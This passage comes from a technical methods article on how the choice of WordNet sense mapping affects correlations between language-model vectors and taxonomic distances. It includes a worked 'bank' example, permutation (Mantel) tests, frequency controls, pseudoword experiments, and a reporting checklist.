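Broad classes, called supersenses, make labeling easier. The three top models averaged 80.7 percent on lexEN's disputed cases with supersenses, compared with 66.3 percent with WordNet's senses. But Open English Wordnet puts "chicken" the meat under food and "chicken" the bird under animals, so the two uses have different supersenses even if a model represents them similarly.

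Using only 39 classes also loses a lot of detail. Dividing WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets among them would give an average of about 2,100 per class. A test using these classes could show whether animals are closer to each other than to foods, but not whether chickens are closer to bantams than to wolves. CoreLex may be more useful for finding words that share a pattern of senses. It can identify every word with both an animal and a food sense, so an experimenter can treat "chicken" and "lamb" the same way instead of deciding case by case.

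| Remedy | "Chicken" as bird and meat | Main cost in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Merge related senses | Together, if the inventory follows Merriam-Webster | Small for neighboring senses, nearly total for distant ones |
| Separate only homonyms | Together, along with the coward and the contest | Most ambiguous words keep one meaning with several positions |
| Broad classes | Apart | Everything below the level of the class |

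### The case for keeping WordNet's own senses

The tree has some justification for separating the two senses of "chicken", since roast chicken is not a living thing. In a test of whether a model has learned hypernym relations, placing the meat near the bird departs from the taxonomy, however natural it seems. People group the two because they are related, although neither is a kind of the other. Adjusting the tree to match this intuition would make it easier to mistake word association for taxonomic knowledge.

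The low agreement among experts applies only to the 363 of 4,917 labels (7.4 percent) that conflicted with the models' answers, so it is less damaging than it first appears. Coarser sense inventories also have arbitrary boundaries, and few were designed with tree distances in mind.

Fine labels also let an experimenter switch to coarser senses later without relabeling the texts. Philippov and colleagues obtained all their coarse scores by looking up existing answers in a table. Such a lookup can't recover fine senses from coarse labels. The relabeled versions of SemCor keep the original label beside the new one, so an experimenter can start with the occurrences on which the original annotators, GPT-5.5 and Gemma all agree. This excludes at least a fifth of the corpus, and probably a larger share of the rare senses, which already have the fewest examples.

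## How can one tell whether a result depends on the sense mapping?

The following invented example compares several sense mappings on the same vectors, and is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose a tree has two branches. One contains the landforms "bank", "shore" and "cliff", and the other contains the financial companies "bank", "lender" and "insurer". Words in the same branch are 2 links apart, and words in different branches are 4 links apart. The model has one vector for "bank", which mostly reflects the financial sense but also partly reflects the land sense. The five distinct words form ten pairs.

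| Pairs | Number of pairs | Model distance | Tree distance, "bank" as land | Tree distance, "bank" as finance | Tree distance, closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shore–cliff, lender–insurer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| shore or cliff with lender or insurer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| bank with lender or insurer | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| bank with shore or cliff | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation is the sum of ten products, one for each pair, divided by √(*S*₁ · *S*₂). Each product is the deviation of the pair's model distance from the average model distance, multiplied by the deviation of its tree distance from the average tree distance. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sums of the squared deviations for the model and the tree.

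The model distances average 3.2, and *S*₁ is 6.6. If "bank" is land, the tree distances also average 3.2, and *S*₂ is 9.6. Row by row, the products come to

2.88 + 2.56 − 1.12 − 0.72 = 3.60

so the correlation is 3.60/√(6.6 × 9.6) = 0.45. If "bank" is finance, the last two terms become positive:

2.88 + 2.56 + 1.68 + 0.48 = 7.60

This gives a correlation of 0.95. Under the closest-sense rule, the tree distances average 2.8, *S*₂ is again 9.6, the products add up to 6.40, and the correlation is 0.80. Without "bank", the six remaining model distances equal the tree distances, so the correlation is 1.00.

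All four calculations use the same vectors. Someone who saw only the 0.45 would think the model had missed much of the taxonomy, and someone who saw only the 1.00, which covers just four words, would think it had learned everything. On a longer list, differences this large occur only when many of the words are ambiguous.

Even the finance synset doesn't give a perfect score, because the vector mixes both senses. Averaging the two senses' tree distances with weights of 3 to 1 gives exactly 2.5 and 3.5, and a correlation of 1.00. But choosing those weights requires looking at the model distances first, which makes the test circular.

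### Repeating the analysis under several mappings

The check that takes the least compute is to keep the vectors and the word list fixed and recompute the correlation under several sense mappings, such as the first-sense rule, the closest-sense rule and senses assigned by hand. This requires no new model runs.

If different sense-mapping rules give results that agree, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice among those rules. The rules could still share a mistake, for example if they all rely on WordNet's old frequency counts. Agreement also means little if the word list has few ambiguous words.

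If the results disagree, leaving out one word at a time shows which words are responsible. In the example with "bank" as land, dropping "bank" raises the correlation from 0.45 to 1.00, while dropping any other word lowers it to about 0.3. The experimenter should choose the main mapping before seeing the results, because reporting the best of several rules overstates the match.

One can compare the effect of the sense mapping with the effect of other choices in the test, such as the layer. *CALE* reports correlations between cosine similarities in XLM-R, a multilingual encoder model, and Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet, which is higher when two synsets share a hypernym deep in the hierarchy. With SemCor's sense labels used throughout, the correlation was 0.19 in layers 1 to 4, 0.34 in layers 14 to 17 and 0.31 in layers 21 to 24. In a test like this one, a mapping that changed the result by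 0.02 would matter much less than the choice of layer.

### Replacing a sense with another sense of the same word

A more targeted test assigns each ambiguous word to another of its senses and recalculates the correlation. For example, "bank" might be changed from the financial institution to the sloping land or the flight maneuver, while its vector stays the same. Repeating this 1,000 times with randomly chosen senses gives a range of correlations to compare with the original.

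| Original mapping compared with random senses | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Clearly higher | The vectors fit the chosen senses better than the words' other senses |
| About the same | The list has few ambiguous words, their senses are close together, or the vectors mix them evenly |
| Clearly lower | The rule picks the wrong sense for many words |

The shrinkage formula roughly predicts how large the difference should be. Suppose 30 of 100 words are ambiguous, the original senses are all correct, and the true correlation is 0.50. Replacing all 30 senses with unrelated ones should lower the correlation to about 0.25. A much smaller drop would suggest that the vectors don't fit the chosen senses much better than the replacements, or that the replacements are close to the original senses. Replacing senses can also change the spread of the tree distances, so the experimenter should check it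 before and after.

An experimenter who has contextual activations from tagged sentences can swap the labels of a word's senses. For "bank", the river sentences would get the institution synset and the financial sentences would get the sloping-land synset. The word forms, their frequencies and the sentences stay the same. If the correlation doesn't fall, the original match must have come from something other than the distinction between the senses.

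That outcome is quite possible, since Ait Hou and Hwa found that the word form strongly influences activations. Their result doesn't cover neighboring senses, such as the two slopes of "bank", because the senses they compared had Wu-Palmer similarities of only 0.10 to 0.22. To reduce the word form's influence, they used 62 words with synonyms to identify the directions in which a word's activations differ from its synonym's. Removing 50 of these directions made the activations of synonyms more alike than those of two senses of one word. An experimenter could run the label exchange with and without these directions to see whether the word form was masking a difference between senses.

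Training can change how far apart a model places the senses of a word. *CALE* reports that in XLM-R, the average cosine distance was 0.13 between two senses of one word and 0.16 between synonyms. After training on pairs of tagged SemCor occurrences, the averages rose to 0.34 and 0.27. In one of the trained models, though, the distances between different senses of the same word correlated only weakly (0.2) with WordNet similarity, so a model that separates a word's senses may not space them as WordNet does.

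### Splitting the results by ambiguity

If wrong synsets are lowering the correlation, the loss should be concentrated in pairs that contain ambiguous words. Suppose the rule picks a wrong synset for a share *q* of the ambiguous words and never for single-sense words. Under the assumptions of the shrinkage formula, the correlations should follow this pattern:

| Pairs | Expected correlation | With *r* = 0.50 and *q* = 0.3 |
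|---|---|---|
| Two single-sense words | *r* | 0.50 |
| One single-sense and one ambiguous word | (1 − *q*) · *r* | 0.35 |
| Two ambiguous words | (1 − *q*)² · *r* | about 0.25 |

The square of the middle value should equal the product of the other two. If the results are close to this pattern, wrong synsets are a plausible cause. If pairs with an ambiguous word do just as well as the rest, the mapping probably isn't the problem. If pairs of two ambiguous words do best, something else must differ between the groups, such as word frequency or the spread of the tree distances.

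The groups can be small. If 30 of 100 words are ambiguous, only 435 of the 4,950 pairs contain two ambiguous words, and they all come from the same 30 words.

One can test the weighted-sum account of static vectors by splitting the ambiguous words again, this time by the share of uses that have the main sense. A rule that picks the main sense should do better when that sense accounts for 90 percent of a word's uses than when it accounts for 55 percent. Even with 20 independent tagged uses, though, an estimated share of 70 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

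A related split in *CALE* shows that a combined score can understate a model's advantage over a rule based only on word form. The task was to decide whether two tagged occurrences express the same synset. A rule that labels every same-word pair "yes" and every other pair "no" gets 65.1 percent when both kinds of answer count equally, and the middle layers of XLM-R got 70.9 percent. When same-word and different-word pairs were scored separately, the rule fell to chance, 50 percent, in each group. XLM-R got 59.1 percent for same-word pairs and 68.4 percent for different-word pairs, so it had information about meaning that the word form doesn't provide. Its first four layers did worse than the rule overall and were at chance for different-word pairs.

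### Controlling for frequency and the number of senses

Word frequency, which is related to the number of senses, also affects the vectors. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the embedding matrices of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B through training. The embeddings' match with human similarity ratings settled early, while their match with frequency rank kept growing as words of similar rank moved closer together. They note that their design can't separate the effect of frequency from some of the other factors they examined.

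The correlation between word frequency and vector distance varies between models. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) compared static vectors of 40 German nouns with people's choices of the odd one out among three words. For BERT base, distances between vectors had a correlation of 0.17 with differences in word frequency, not far below their correlation of 0.24 with human judgments. For fastText, the correlations were 0.08 with frequency differences and 0.51 with human judgments.

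Iaia and colleagues used two kinds of control. The first was partial correlation, as in the previous example of context-only vectors. For the second, they trained a regression on several hundred other words to predict a word's vector from a property such as frequency. They then subtracted the prediction from each test word's vector, which removes only the property's linear effects, and recomputed the distances. Removing concreteness (how closely a word is tied to sensory experience) substantially weakened the match with human judgments, but removing frequency did not.

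Controls can also remove too much. WordNet separates physical entities from abstractions just below the root, so a taxonomic test that controlled for concreteness would lose part of the taxonomy. General words such as "animal" are often frequent, so a drop in the correlation after controlling for frequency doesn't prove that the original match was spurious. Reporting the correlation both with and without the control is safer.

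To control for the number of senses, the experimenter can use the logarithm of the number of sense combinations for each word pair as the control variable in the partial correlation. A difference works as the control for frequency if words of similar frequency have similar vectors. But the difference in the number of senses is zero both for two single-sense words, which have only one combination, and for two words with ten senses each, where the closest-sense rule can choose among 100. If the closest-sense rule gives a higher correlation than other rules and controlling for the logarithm removes the advantage, the advantage probably came from the number of senses.

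### Shuffling whole words

If the 4,950 pairs from 100 words were independent, any correlation above about 0.03 would pass the usual 5 percent significance test. But pairs that share a word aren't independent. The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases, takes this into account by shuffling words instead of pairs:

1. Compute the correlation between the model distances and the tree distances.
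2. Randomly reassign the vectors among the words, so that "bank" might get the vector of "cliff" in every pair.
3. Recompute all the model distances and the correlation.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the original.

In the five-word example, the correlation is 0.95 with "bank" as finance. Five words can be arranged in 120 ways, and 12 of these arrangements give the same correlation because they only swap words within a branch. No arrangement gives a higher correlation, so the p-value is 12/120 = 0.10. Shuffling the ten tree distances separately, instead of the words, would give a p-value of 1/210, or about 0.005, which is far too low. Without "bank", even the perfect correlation has a p-value of 8/24 = 0.33, because four words can form two pairs in only three ways.

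*A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016) lists several uses of the test in linguistics, such as comparing differences in language with geographical distance. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) applies the same idea to models and brain responses, using 1,000 shuffles and shuffling the labels before computing the distances. The shuffles in Nava and Wyart's study also move whole vectors.

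However, the Mantel test often finds a relation between unrelated variables when each changes gradually across a map. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of such variables. At the 5 percent level, a valid test should find a relation in 5 percent of cases. With 50 locations and the most gradual variation, the Mantel test found one in 25 to 40 percent, and with 200 locations in up to 55 percent. Controlling for geographical distance with a partial Mantel test didn't solve the problem. Shuffling breaks up the similarity between neighboring locations, so the shuffled correlations vary less than those between unshuffled maps of unrelated variables.

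Word lists could have a similar problem, because "dog" and "hunting dog", or ten terms from chemistry, are more like neighboring locations than independent samples. The simulations don't show how large the error would be for words. Sensible precautions include keeping one form per lemma, shuffling closely related words as a group, and repeating the test on a separate word list.

A low p-value also doesn't show which mapping is better. On a long list, the first-sense and closest-sense rules could both have low p-values but quite different correlations. To compare them, the experimenter can repeatedly draw a random half of the words, compute both correlations on that half, and see how often the same rule gives the higher correlation.

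### Changing the context of one word

The matched sentence frames described earlier test this directly for contextual activations, because they keep the word and change its context. If the activation for "bank" moves toward the correct branch after each kind of cue, and moves more than the activations for the control words do, then giving every occurrence of "bank" the same synset is a poor mapping. If it doesn't move, labeling each occurrence separately will probably help little at that layer.

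Some evidence suggests that context moves words in the direction people expect. *CALE* includes results for 340 English word pairs that people rated for similarity in two passages. "Put" and "give", for example, scored 2.88 in a passage about putting something into words and giving orders, and 7.83 in one about putting and giving support. In XLM-R's middle layers, the change in cosine similarity between the two passages correlated at 0.69 with the change in ratings, compared with only 0.18 in the first layers. These are human ratings rather than WordNet distances, and a left-to-right model might do worse than XLM-R.

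Scott and colleagues measured how far apart two uses of a word are, which doesn't show whether either use moved toward the right WordNet branch. They also kept only sentence pairs that led the model to sufficiently different next-token predictions. This makes sense for studying how models separate meanings, but it leaves out cases where the model may have failed to separate them, so the results can't show how often a context leads the model to do so.

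The distance measure also affects the result. In GPT-2 Small, the late-layer drop in distance disappeared when the researchers first converted the activations into scores for each possible next token. An apparent lack of movement in a late layer is therefore worth checking with a second measure.

### Pseudowords with known senses

With real words, nobody knows exactly which senses a vector contains or in what proportions. Pseudowords avoid this problem. A pseudoword merges two words into one artificial form, such as "structalade", so its senses are the two original words and its sense frequencies are the frequencies of those words.

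Regneri and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, created theirs from a collection of recipes and a collection of children's stories in four steps:

1. They kept words that occurred in at least 300 documents and paired words whose frequencies differed by no more than a factor of ten.
2. They chose the 50 pairs with the most dissimilar word2vec vectors, using each word only once.
3. They gave each pair a new name that resembled both words and did not occur in the text.
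4. They replaced either all occurrences of the two words or half of them, and trained six-layer GPT-2 models from scratch.

The whole project, with 50 versions of the texts and three training runs for each, took about 75 hours on one graphics processor, so pseudoword experiments are practical at this scale.

As described earlier, activations in the middle layers shifted toward the intended meaning, and in neutral sentences they were closer to the more frequent one. But the cue for the intended meaning was one of the original words, as in "like the other marmelade", and the researchers measured the activation at the end of the sentence. Some of the shift could therefore come from the cue word rather than from a new reading of "structalade". A cue such as "on toast", placed before the pseudoword, would be a better test.

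These pseudowords are also more extreme than real homonyms. Their average neighbor distance was 0.36 in the recipe vectors and 0.40 in the stories, both 0.08 higher than for real homonyms. Some pairs mix parts of speech, such as "push" and "singer", so grammar alone can separate their meanings.

Regneri and colleagues didn't compare the vectors with WordNet, but their method could be adapted to do so. The experimenter would start with nouns that have one sense, such as "bedbug" and "penknife", and measure the taxonomic correlation on the original text. They would then merge the two words into "penbug", retrain, and test each sense mapping on a word whose senses are known. They could also vary how often each sense occurs and how far apart the senses are in the hierarchy.

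Suppose an experimenter merges 20 words from a list of 100 into 10 pseudowords, which leaves 90 words. A mapping that picks the rarer sense of every pseudoword is wrong for 11 percent of the new list. If the correlation was 0.50 before the merger and the frequent senses dominate the vectors, the shrinkage formula predicts a correlation of about 0.40. Comparing this prediction with the measured correlation would show how well the formula's assumptions hold.

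For older static vectors such as word2vec's, a rough version of the test needs no training. The experimenter can replace the vectors of "bedbug" and "penknife" with their frequency-weighted sum. Arora and colleagues found that such sums were close to the vectors that training produced for merged words, with cosines of 0.86 to 0.92 in word2vec, even when they retrained all the word vectors.

Pseudowords are less useful for testing related senses. Merging "mango" and "papaya" creates a word for a broader kind of fruit, not a word with two related senses like "chicken", which names both an animal and its meat. A mapping that handles pseudowords well could still fail on regular polysemy.

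### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the effect of the mapping, and repeat many of these checks themselves, if a paper includes:

- the WordNet edition, the part of speech, and the treatment of synsets with several parents
- the sense mapping in one sentence, including how it breaks ties
- the word list, with each word's synset or synsets, number of senses and frequency
- the number of words that each filter removed
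- the model, the layer, and the prompt or source of the sentences
- the correlation under at least one other mapping, and for single-sense words alone
- the result of replacing senses, and of controlling for frequency and the number of senses
- a p-value or margin of error based on whole words rather than pairs
- the table of model distances, so that others can try a different mapping without running the model
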